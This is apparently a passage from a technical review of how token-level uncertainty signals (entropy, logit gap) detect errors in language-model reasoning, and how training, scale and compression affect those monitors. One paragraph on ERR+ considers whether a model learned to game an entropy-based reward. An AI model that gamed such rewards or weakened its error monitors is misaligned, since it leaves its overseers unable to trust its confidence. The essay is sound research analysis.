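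The two groups also aren't clearly separated. Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA-Diamond is classified as persistent, although the score was 0.30 for the first 400 tokens and 0.27 for the whole response. GPT-4o on the same benchmark is classified as committed with a gain of 0.005.

A simpler explanation for the commitment point is also possible. The team had only one response per question, and in Zhou and colleagues' data the first 1,000 tokens carried information about the question but not about the individual response. The commitment point may often be where the opening has shown how hard the question is, whether or not the model has committed to anything.

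Wrong responses also tend to be longer, so a score over the whole response can reflect length instead of uncertainty. To control for this, Thoria and colleagues deleted everything the model wrote after its final answer, but the reasoning before the answer can still differ in length. Since the maximum of a signal can't fall as text gets longer, the whole-response features still carry information about length, and some of the apparent persistent uncertainty may reflect length. The team also found no systematic difference in length between the committed and persistent groups, but that comparison is between model-dataset pairs, not between right and wrong responses within a pair.

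Whether sampling several answers helps detect errors should depend on which of the two patterns a model shows. A model that has committed to a wrong approach should repeat the same wrong answer, which makes agreement misleading, while a persistently uncertain model should give different answers. To test this, Thoria and colleagues drew 15 responses to each GPQA-Diamond question from three models. Agreement detected errors much better than the uncertainty of a single response for all three, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. This held even for Gemma 4 31B, a committed model, for which agreement was expected to fail. Adding the single-response signals to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma and by 0.035 and 0.045 for two persistently uncertain Qwen models. If the theory is right, Gemma should have gained the most, but all three gains are too uncertain to rank.

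The team ranked questions by the model's confidence in one response and skipped the repeated sampling for the most confident ones. For Gemma, skipping 30% of questions missed none of the 20 that the majority vote got wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, skipping 20% missed none of 24, and skipping 30% missed about two. A token-level monitor can apparently be used to choose which questions to sample repeatedly, even though it is a poor substitute for the sampling itself. It is unclear whether the share of questions that can safely be skipped differs between committed and persistent models, since the difference here comes from about two questions.

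### Entropy of sampled answers

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, uses "entropy" differently. After each step of a solution, Zhao sampled five short continuations and computed the entropy of their final answers. The entropy is zero if all five answers agree, and 0.67 nats if three are 12 and two are 15. This method is closer to checking agreement between samples at every step. It is not a token-level monitor, because it doesn't use next-token probabilities and needs about 25 extra continuations per question.

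Zhao calls a chain monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, monotone chains on GSM8K were right 93.2% of the time and other chains 81.7%. On MATH-500 the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) registered an analysis plan in advance and repeated the test on both full benchmarks. With the same model, the gap was 9.6 points on GSM8K (95% interval 5.6 to 13.8) and 27.5 points on MATH-500 (16.6 to 38.5). Zhao found gaps of 11.5 and 33.3 points, so the result replicated well for this model, even though the protocols differ in several ways.

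However, a simpler measure, the entropy after the last step, had a higher AUROC than the monotone flag in all eight combinations of model and benchmark that Cochran tested. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, the figures were 0.771 and 0.569. A yes-or-no flag is at a disadvantage on AUROC because it leaves many ties. Part of the entropy's advantage also comes from the scoring, since Cochran counted a response as right if the majority of the five final samples used to compute the entropy was right. On 100 problems where Cochran could score the chain's own answer instead, the AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, still well above the flag's.

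The two studies disagree about how much of the signal appears early in the chain. Zhao found that the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap. Cochran found 50% on GSM8K and only 22% on MATH-500 with the same model. For this kind of entropy, later readings seem to add a lot, especially on harder problems.

### A calibration result that looks like decay

Zhao did use token probabilities in a separate test, and the result seems to show that they become less trustworthy as reasoning goes on. Calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The confidence score behind these numbers was:

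confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ + 1.5)))

where ℓ is the mean log probability of the tokens in the step. Since ℓ can't be above zero, the confidence can't exceed 0.818. At the first step, all 300 solutions in the test scored between 0.802 and 0.818.

Because confidence is almost constant, the calibration error is roughly the difference between 0.81 and the accuracy. The model got 63% of the 300 problems right, which gives an error of 0.18 at the first step. Zhao notes that mean confidence hardly changed at later steps, so the error of 0.312 at the eighth step corresponds to an accuracy of about 50%. But only 42 solutions had an eighth step according to one of Zhao's tables, and 25 according to another, and these were probably for harder problems.

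The rise therefore most likely reflects the lower accuracy of solutions with many steps rather than a loss of information in the token probabilities at late positions. Following the same long solutions from first step to last would distinguish between these explanations. Cochran did not retest this result. The result also provides little evidence about long reasoning, because Zhao's GSM8K solutions average only 235 tokens.

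### Did the token budget break the flag?

Cochran also applied the monotone flag to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Only 17 of its 1,319 chains on GSM8K and 3 of its 500 on MATH-500 were monotone, about one in a hundred. The flag therefore treats nearly every chain as suspect, which makes it useless for picking out the bad ones.

The token budget is one possible explanation. Cochran cut off every chain at 600 tokens, which truncated about 18% of the distilled model's chains on GSM8K and 58% on MATH-500 in samples of 50 problems.

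Truncation can't explain most of the failure, though. If 82% of the GSM8K chains fitted the budget, about 1,080 were complete. Even if all 17 monotone chains were among those, they would make up less than 2%. The same calculation for MATH-500 gives about 1.4%. When Cochran raised the budget for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 600 to 1,280 tokens, truncation fell from 36% to 3%, but the share of monotone chains only moved from 14.6% to 14.4%. Cochran did not rerun the flag on the distilled model with a larger budget.

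The number of steps doesn't explain it either. More steps give the entropy more chances to rise, but Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 and the distilled model on GSM8K both had a median of eight entropy readings per chain, and 15.7% of Llama's chains were monotone. Step counts also depend on how the chain is split. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, splitting at blank lines gave a median of 7 steps, while splitting at every line break gave 25.

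A likelier cause is the separate 150-token limit on each sampled continuation. A model trained to reason at length may still be thinking when it reaches that limit. The GSM8K scoring then takes the last number in the unfinished text as the answer, which would make the entropy fluctuate. The model's low GSM8K accuracy (34%) fits this explanation. Cochran attributes the low accuracy to the 600-token budget, but truncating 18% of the chains can lower accuracy by only about 18 points. The explanation is still an inference, because Cochran did not vary the 150-token limit. Training may also have changed how the model's uncertainty develops.

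The underlying uncertainty was still detectable in the distilled model. Entropy after the last step had an AUROC of 0.812 on GSM8K and 0.786 on MATH-500, although these figures have the same scoring problem described above.

### What the first 300 tokens show

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat uncertainty as a curve over the response. At every token they record the entropy, p(1 − p) for the chosen token, and a gradient-based estimate of how strongly the prediction depends on the model's parameters. They do this for both the next token and the eventual answer, which gives six curves. From each curve they take five numbers: the means over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope, and how well a straight line fits. They then train a separate classifier for each model and dataset to predict from these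 30 numbers whether the answer is right.

Across five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.807 with the whole response and 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. The full profile includes a gradient estimate that needs an extra pass through the network, so it is not a token-level monitor. But the next-token entropy curve alone reached 0.788 for Qwen-2.5, the model with the highest whole-response score.

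On GSM8K, many of the 300-token "prefixes" probably contain the whole response for models that write short solutions. Zhao's solutions from a larger Qwen2.5 model averaged only 235 tokens. The prefix results therefore don't establish that errors show up early or that the rest of the chain adds little.

The test also can't separate errors from hard questions, because Grünefeld and colleagues generated only one response per question. Their profile may distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question better than the simple averages Zhou and colleagues tested on early tokens, since it also uses the shape of the curve. Still, a good part of the 0.801 probably reflects question difficulty.

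The shape of the uncertainty curve is a less stable clue to errors than its level. Most of the measures were higher in wrong responses in all five models. But the curves were straighter for right responses in Llama-3.1 and for wrong responses in the reasoning-trained models. The paper's abstract reports a steeper decline for right responses, while its discussion reports a steeper decline for wrong ones. The detailed results mostly support the abstract.

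### A drop in entropy after thousands of tokens

In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) worked with much longer chains. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, their three models' average response lengths ranged from about 6,000 to 22,600 tokens. They avoided dilution by not scoring the reasoning tokens. After each step, they inserted a prompt such as "The answer is", let the model write an interim answer, and averaged the entropy over that answer's tokens.

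In 100 problems from a separate collection, this entropy started high, then dropped and stayed low. Fewer than 20% of interim answers were correct before the drop, compared with more than 60% after it. The drop came 30% to 34% of the way through the chain on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. The published average curve may exaggerate how abrupt the change is, because Xu, He and colleagues aligned the chains at their sharpest drop before averaging them, which would produce a steep drop even with random curves. However, they also report abrupt drops in individual chains.

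To detect the drop while the model is still writing, they use CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for spotting a change in a stream of measurements. From the 100 problems they estimate how interim-answer entropy is distributed before the drop, f₀, and after it, f₁. Each new reading Hᵢ then adds or subtracts evidence:

Zᵢ = log( f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ) )

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ), starting from S₀ = 0

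The detector stops the reasoning when S reaches a threshold. Suppose seven steps give Z values of −1, 2, −1, −2, 2, 2 and 2, and the threshold is 5. S is then 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 4 and 6. The single high Z value at the second step is not enough to reach the threshold, so the detector stops the reasoning only at the seventh step.

Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, stopping this way used 11.1% fewer tokens and gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 64.3% when the models finished their reasoning. Two other stopping rules reached 59.8% and 58.7%. So the entropy of an interim answer is still useful after many thousands of tokens, at least for deciding when to stop.

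It is weaker evidence of error detection. Correct responses to AIME 2025 ended with higher values of S than incorrect ones, but the comparison pools responses to different questions. Weighting votes by the final S improved on a plain majority vote. With 64 responses from one of the models, the gain was 3.33 points, or one more problem solved out of 30.

The final S also depends on the response's length. Every confident step after the drop adds to S, so a response that spends 40 steps checking its answer will usually score higher than one that stops after five. Confident steps add just as much to S when the answer is wrong.

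### Entropy where errors begin

A more direct approach is to find the error in the text and look at the entropy there. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on problems from AIME and AMC, another American mathematics competition. They split each response at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid, with human checks. They defined the start of an error as the point where an invalid segment follows a valid one.

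Mean entropy spiked in the segments where errors began, and invalid segments in general had higher mean entropy than valid ones. This supports the idea that token entropy carries local information about errors, which averaging over the whole response can obscure.

A spike doesn't necessarily mean an error. Using spikes to detect errors also requires knowing how many occur in sound reasoning, and the concentration of entropy in transition words suggests that there are many. In more than 20% of the failed responses, at least one new attempt from the last valid segment reached the right answer. The model seems to have been able to continue either correctly or incorrectly from those points, so a spike marks a risk of error whether or not the response turns out to be right.

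When entropy right after a paragraph break is unusually high for that response, Zhu and colleagues' method tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest mean entropy. Because the threshold comes from the response's own history and applies to a single token, a longer chain does not dilute the signal.

They also report that over 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the response. This relative position depends on how much the model writes after the error. An error at token 1,500 is halfway through a 3,000-token response but only 15% of the way through a 10,000-token one. Wrong responses in this study were much longer than right ones, mostly because the model kept writing after the error. Some of the concentration of errors near the start therefore reflects the length of the text that followed them.

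This also helps reconcile the finding with that of Zhou and colleagues, who found no within-question signal in the first 1,000 tokens. Their responses averaged about 10,000 tokens, so the first 30% of a typical response covers about 3,000, and many errors may start after the first 1,000.

### Length as a confounder

Response length predicts errors by itself. In Zhao's 300 problems, trusting the solutions with fewer steps worked about as well as using the monotone flag. The two scored 0.310 and 0.311 on a measure of the error rate among accepted answers, where lower is better. The flag does add some information beyond length, because its correlation with correctness remained significant after a correction for length in Zhao's data and in six of Cochran's eight combinations. A token-level monitor that has not passed a check like this may only be measuring response length.

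How much length leaks into the score depends on how the monitor reduces thousands of readings to one. If a chain simply continues with more tokens of the same kind, the common rules respond differently:

| Rule | Effect of a longer chain |
|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | No change on average, but a local spike counts for less |
| Maximum, or the top k tokens | Uncertainty rises |
| Worst window | Uncertainty rises |
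| CUSUM after the entropy drop | Confidence rises |

The mean is the only one of these without a built-in tilt, and it is also the one that dilution hurts most.

It is still unclear whether token count itself weakens the signal. Thoria, Zhao, Cochran and Grünefeld each worked mainly with single responses to each question, and many of those responses were short. In several of Thoria and colleagues' pairs, the 2,048-token prefix gave exactly the same score as the whole response, which suggests that few responses were longer. The clearest evidence from chains of many thousands of tokens comes from Xu, He and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues. Both found better results for late tokens, which suggests that some of the signal survives in long chains and that averaging over the whole response hides part of it.

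A direct test would compare right and wrong responses of similar token length to the same question, and check whether the AUROC is lower for long responses than for short ones. Xu, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem on AIME 2025, and Zhou and colleagues sampled 512. These samples should be enough to try the test on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

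## Do larger models and reasoning-trained models still show their uncertainty?

The logit gap's within-question AUROC of 0.615 is an average over five models that differ a lot. Zhou and colleagues give each model's figures, averaged over the two AIME sets and GPQA-Diamond. The accuracy column shows how often a majority vote over 256 responses was right.

| Model | Majority-vote accuracy | Within-question AUROC, logit gap (first to twentieth) | Within-question AUROC, negative entropy |
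|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 0.674 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6% | 0.647 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 62.1% | 0.656 | 0.666 |
| Gemma 4-26B-A4B | 91.4% | 0.568 | 0.482 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.0% | 0.529 | 0.510 |

### Five models are not a scaling law

There is only weak evidence that errors get harder to detect as models grow. The logit gap works less well for the larger model in both the Qwen and Gemma families, but the difference between the two Qwen models is only 0.027, and it reversed in a second set of responses, where the 32B model scored 0.672 and the 8B model 0.662. The Gemma difference appeared again in the second set (0.699 for the smaller model and 0.594 for the larger). But GPT-OSS-20B came last both times, although it is smaller than Qwen3-32B.

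The models differ in more than size. Gemma 4-26B-A4B and GPT-OSS-20B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The "A4B" in the Gemma model's name means about 4 billion active parameters, so the two Gemma models have about the same number of active parameters.

Accuracy changes too, and the two most accurate models have the two lowest AUROCs for the logit gap. One possible reason is that a strong model no longer makes the mistakes it was unsure about, so its remaining mistakes are mostly confident. Another is that the models are tested on different questions, because only questions with mixed results count, and a strong model has fewer and harder ones. Gemma 4-26B-A4B's majority vote solved about 28 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 29 of 30 in AIME 2025. A fair test of size would use models from one family with the same training and compare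 them on questions where all of them have mixed results.

For the Qwen models, the choice of signal affects AUROC more than model size does. Switching from entropy to the logit gap raises AUROC by about 0.17 for the 8B model and 0.15 for the 32B model. For Gemma 4-E4B, entropy is slightly better than the logit gap. The best part of the response to score also depends on the model. Using only the last 1,000 tokens raises the logit gap's AUROC from 0.529 to 0.584 for GPT-OSS-20B, but lowers it from 0.568 to 0.533 for Gemma 4-26B-A4B.

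Entropy thresholds don't transfer between models. Mean entropy on ordinary word tokens was 0.27 nats for Gemma 4-26B-A4B and 0.89 nats for GPT-OSS-20B. An alarm set at 0.5 nats would flag an ordinary word of average entropy from GPT-OSS-20B.

### A 685-billion-parameter model

Much larger models can still show uncertainty when they are wrong, at least when the comparison pools different questions. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 (about 685 billion parameters) on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The model answered each question once, at temperature zero. Sun calculated entropy from the probabilities of the ten answer letters, rescaled to add up to 1. Mean entropy was 0.844 nats for right answers and 1.567 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of 2.30 (log 10).

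If both groups followed normal curves with the standard deviations Sun reports, the AUROC would be about 0.78. But much of that could come from differences in accuracy between subjects, since the model got 14% of history questions right and 81% of business questions. A monitor that ignored the model's output and scored each question only by its subject's failure rate would have an AUROC of about 0.74 on Sun's counts.

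The entropy figures may also be mislabelled. For right answers, their mean and standard deviation match those of the negative log-likelihood to six decimal places. This would happen if the software recorded −log of the top option's probability instead of the entropy. The conclusion would be much the same, because the mean top probability was higher for right answers than for wrong ones (0.554 against 0.249).

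Sun used the scores to flag uncertain answers and ask those questions again. This raised overall accuracy from 60.7% to 84.0%, close to the 84.3% from asking every question twice. The same procedure on three other models allows a rough comparison. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Sun's published figures. The AUROC treats the flag as a yes-or-no score on first answers. The last three models had looser thresholds, so an answer had to be more uncertain to be flagged.

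| Model | Answers flagged | Flagged answers right | Other answers right | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.1% | 42.6% | 89.1% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 21.0% | 31.7% | 87.7% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57.5% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.2% | 77.8% | 88.3% | 0.58 |

The flag works slightly better for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one, and much better for the DeepSeek models than for either. A different threshold might help the Qwen models, since the current one flags more than half of all answers even though the models are right about 80% of the time. These results don't suggest that the signal weakens as models get larger.

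### How reinforcement learning changes entropy

Training has a more direct effect on token probabilities. The usual method for reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which software checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model first writes a group of responses to each question. A right response earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the algorithm converts these rewards into advantages:

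A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight responses are right, each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, whether or not the token affected the result.

The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, derive the push on the written token's logit as roughly:

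A · (1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gave to that token. In a right response from the example, the push is 0.017 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.87 for one with 0.5, which is fifty times as large. Tokens the model was already sure of hardly move.

Rewarding a model's most likely token makes that token even more likely, which lowers entropy. Training often rewards such tokens because the model usually writes its most likely token. Penalising such a token in a wrong response raises entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found through theory and experiments that rewarded tokens (those with positive advantages) cause most of the loss of entropy.

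The loss is avoidable, though. GRPO limits how far one batch of training can change a token's probability, which favours tokens that are already likely. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can only rise to 0.012 before the update stops pushing it higher. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy increased instead of collapsing. Less varied training data made the collapse worse.

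Earlier training also affects entropy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models that had different amounts of supervised fine-tuning, or training on example solutions, before reinforcement learning. After 5.8 passes over the examples, a model lost 64% of its entropy in the first 150 steps of reinforcement learning, 2.7 times the loss after a single pass. So two reasoning-trained models can have very different entropy for reasons unrelated to how often they are wrong.

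### The tokens that carry the learning

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the text this learning takes place. Of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672 nats. The uncertain tokens, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, were often transition words, as in Guan and colleagues' data.

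The team then ran reinforcement learning with updates only from the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, accuracy changed by these amounts:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +5.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +7.7 points | +11.0 points |

Training only on the other four fifths greatly reduced performance. The benefit seems to grow with model size, though it may partly reflect longer responses. On AIME 2024, the 32B model's average response grew from about 9,600 to 12,200 tokens.

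After reinforcement learning, the forking tokens were mostly in the same positions. Wang and colleagues scored the same text with Qwen3-14B before and after training, and 86.7% of the positions in the top fifth for entropy were the same, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Tokens that started with high entropy tended to gain more, whereas Jin and colleagues saw entropy collapse under standard settings. Wang and colleagues' looser upper limit on updates, 28%, probably explains much of the difference. The positions worth monitoring may therefore stay the same after training, even if the level of entropy changes.

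He and colleagues later showed that high entropy only makes it *possible* for a token to matter. If Y is the next token and R is whether the final answer turns out right, then given the text so far:

I(Y; R) ≤ H(Y)

The choice of a token can't give more information about the result than the token's entropy. When a response is equally likely to be right or wrong, the uncertainty about the result is 0.69 nats, so a token with an entropy of 0.01 nats can remove at most 1.4% of it. A token with an entropy of 1 nat could determine whether the response is right, or it could just be a choice between equally good words.

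This bound applies to which token the model picks, so it doesn't rule out a correlation between the entropy value itself and errors.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one kind of token at a time. Training only on the confident tokens in correct responses made entropy collapse, and took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy as training on the uncertain ones. Training on tokens from incorrect responses preserved more entropy. The reward was the same in each case, so how much uncertainty a model still shows depends partly on which tokens its developers train it on.

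### The same model before and after training

Lower entropy does not necessarily make a monitor worse. If training halved the entropy of every response, right or wrong, the AUROC would stay the same. The monitor depends on the difference in entropy between right and wrong responses, and comparing versions of the same model would give the best evidence of whether that difference remains.

Jin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after GRPO training. Before training, correct responses generally had a higher average log probability per token than incorrect ones. Training raised the average for both groups and narrowed the gap between them. The gap narrowed more when they added a reward for low entropy, and less when they added one for high entropy. They interpret the narrowing as a loss of discrimination, but they compare distributions and don't report an AUROC. If the spread within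 each group shrank in proportion to the gap, log probability would still rank correct responses above incorrect ones as well as it did before.

The two DeepSeek models in Sun's data suggest the opposite. The flag had about the same AUROC for the Reasoner as for the standard model, and it marked far fewer of the Reasoner's answers. But this comparison also pools questions. In Cochran's reproduction study, too, the entropy of sampled answers still predicted errors in a distilled reasoning model.

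Instruction tuning, which trains a base model that only continues text to follow requests as an assistant, has a clearer effect on calibration. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 short factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The last three columns, calculated from their published counts, show how often answers above and below a confidence of 0.95 were right.

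| Model | Calibration error, base → tuned | At least 0.95: base | At least 0.95: tuned | Below 0.95: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 96% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 97% | 74% | 22% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 97% | 89% | 31% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 97% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 96% | 77% | 22% |

Answers given with a confidence of 0.95 were right about that often in the base models, but not in the tuned ones, where the number of wrong answers at that level rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The tuned models' confident answers were still right far more often than their other answers. Using this threshold alone as a yes-or-no score gives AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.77. Instruction tuning badly damaged calibration, but the probabilities remained useful for ranking answers to different questions.

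In the paper's own comparison, AUROC falls from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones. These scores are for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings disagree. The paper describes sampling only for wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, so the low score may come from cases selected for being hard to detect. In 68% of those cases, the tuned models repeated the same wrong answer, which would defeat any monitor based on agreement.

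Prompt format explains part of the overconfidence. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three tuned models without the chat template, the formatting that marks user and assistant turns. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The corresponding base models made 63, 92 and 18 such errors. The paper attributes most of the effect to the models' weights, but for Qwen and LLaMA, removing the template eliminated most of the errors beyond the base models' counts. A threshold set in one prompt format is therefore worth rechecking in another.

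Huang and colleagues trace the change in the weights to two stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning first lowers entropy. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then widens the logit gaps. The usual preference objective keeps rewarding a wider gap even when the model lacks the knowledge to support the answer. Capping the gap during training reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

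These results come from short answers, so they may not carry over to chains of thousands of tokens. None of the comparisons measures within-question AUROC on long reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, which is needed to tell whether that training weakens the signal.

### When confidence earns the reward

Some developers go further and reward confidence directly. Zhou and colleagues list methods that use high self-certainty or low entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model can train on questions without an answer key. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Agarwal and colleagues that minimising entropy alone improves accuracy on reasoning tasks.

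In the earlier example, 60% of a model's chains lead to 12 and 40% to 15. Rewarding certainty will tend to push the 60% towards 100%. Accuracy on this question then rises from 60% towards 100% if 12 is right, but falls from 40% towards zero if 15 is right. Average accuracy across questions goes up when the model's most common answer is usually right.

After this training, the model is equally certain whether its answer is right or wrong. Its earlier uncertainty was a by-product of how it had learned to answer, so it could serve as separate evidence about whether the answer was right. Now, low uncertainty is partly a sign that the training worked. Sampling more responses doesn't recover the lost information, because the responses all agree.

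Certainty can also be a poor reward during training. Some methods reinforce the more certain of several responses to the same question, which helps only if right responses tend to be more certain than wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question AUROC of self-certainty was 0.529, so a reward based on it would be higher for the wrong response in about 47% of right–wrong pairs.

Jiang and colleagues try to get the benefits with less of this risk. They noticed that entropy drops more often and more sharply in right responses than in wrong ones on AIME 2024, although their main comparison pools responses to different questions. Their method, ERR+, rewards the drops instead of a low level of entropy, so the model can still be uncertain while it explores. For a reasoning text of T tokens, the score is:

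rₜ = max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − 0.01, 0)

ERR = Σ rₜ / log(T + 1)

If five tokens have entropies of 0.1, 1.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 nats, the two drops add up to 1.78 and the score is 0.99. The reward for a correct answer is then 1 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 1.30, with a cap of 1.5. A wrong answer gets no bonus for its drops. A second phase of training rewards correct responses that are shorter than others to the same question.

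Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 84.2% for Qwen3-4B and 84.0% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 81.8% and 81.7% under ordinary GRPO. Responses also became shorter. The main reported result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model is 68.4%, against 64.2% for GRPO, but that is the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1%. PEAR, which penalises entropy itself during reasoning, scored only 78.2% on Qwen3-4B and 77.2% on Qwen3-8B. This fits the idea that a model needs some uncertain tokens to reason well.

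It is less clear that the entropy drops caused the gains. After the first phase, the 1.5B model's responses to grade-school arithmetic problems averaged 1,612 tokens, with entropy drops totalling about 281 nats. The published formula would give a bonus of about 11 for these drops, but the bonus is capped at 0.5. Nearly every correct response would therefore get the same reward of 1.5, regardless of how its entropy changed. Either the code differs from the published formula, or something else in the training explains much of the improvement.

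Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to game the reward by raising its entropy just to lower it again. Total rises and total drops in entropy stayed about equal. But apart from the 0.01 allowance, these totals can differ only by the change in entropy from the first token to the last, so they will be almost equal in any long response. The number of switches between rising and falling entropy dropped from 1,013 to 610 per response, but responses also shortened from 2,281 to 1,324 tokens, so the rate per token barely changed. The check found no evidence of gaming, but could not have ruled it out.

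Giving the bonus only to right answers is a safeguard during training, but it doesn't guarantee that entropy will still distinguish right from wrong responses afterwards. The model doesn't have the grade while it is generating a response, so the sharp entropy drops it learned to produce may also appear in wrong responses. An operator using entropy to monitor a model trained this way would have to measure the AUROC again after training.

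A safer kind of reward depends on whether the model's confidence was justified. For example, the squared-error penalty for a confidence of 0.9 is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a calibration reward to the usual correctness reward and reports better calibration on new kinds of tasks than training with the correctness reward alone. The confidence it measures is a number the model writes in its output.

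However, better calibration doesn't ensure better error detection. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three such methods reduced calibration error while AUROC got worse during training. Adding a round of supervised training beforehand, which widened the range of confidence values the models used, improved both. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that the two goals require conflicting changes to the model's weights, and train them separately.

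*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) applies this approach to token probabilities. It reserves two tokens that the model doesn't otherwise use and trains their relative probability to predict whether the answer is right. The ordinary reward still trains the model to answer correctly. Reading the result takes a monitor as little compute as reading entropy, but the method requires access to the model's training and questions with known answers.

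## What happens when written reasoning is compressed?

Developers can shorten written reasoning by training a model on reasoning chains with text deleted, by rewarding or prompting it for brevity, or by stopping it early. Some of these methods can raise entropy, while others can lower it.

### Deleting the predictable text

Deletion methods often assume that text the model found easy to predict adds little. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, split each chain at blank lines and add up the token entropies in each step. They then prove a bound for a step S and the final answer A:

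I(S; A | all other steps) ≤ H(S | earlier steps)

The wording of a low-entropy step gives little information about the answer beyond what the other steps already give. This bound doesn't measure whether the model needs the step for its computation. In the line "17 × 6 = 102", for example, the result follows from the left side, so its entropy is near zero, but the model may still need the 102 written out to do the next step.

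Li and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning on 50 maths problems, replaced some of the steps with a placeholder, and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy held when they removed up to 80% of the steps, starting with those with the lowest entropy. It began to fall at about 40% when they removed steps at random, and immediately when they removed high-entropy steps first. In larger tests, removing the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy left accuracy on MATH-500 at 88.2% with 30% fewer tokens, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 63.3% to 56.7%.

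Removing low-entropy steps has less of an advantage over random removal than it appears to, because the comparison is based on steps instead of tokens. The 80% of steps with the lowest entropy held only about 40% of the tokens. A random 40% of steps also holds about 40% of the tokens, and random removal began to hurt performance at that point. Per token removed, the two strategies may be about equally safe.

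The team then trained the model on pruned chains and applied reinforcement learning. The model's reasoning on AIME 2024 shrank from 15,843 to 6,839 tokens, with an accuracy of 57.1%. A monitor therefore has token probabilities from less than half as many tokens, and those probabilities come from the retrained model. Some of the tokens are placeholders, and their entropy reflects the model's choice to skip a step.

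### Does entropy mark the text that matters?

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares strategies more fairly by giving each the same token budget. The researchers sampled eight chains per question from six models, two each from the GPT-OSS, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families. The questions came from three years of AIME, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They kept between 1% and 90% of each chain, put the selected text back in the model's thinking block, and had the model answer immediately. They scored each strategy by the share of full-chain accuracy it retained, averaged over the budgets.

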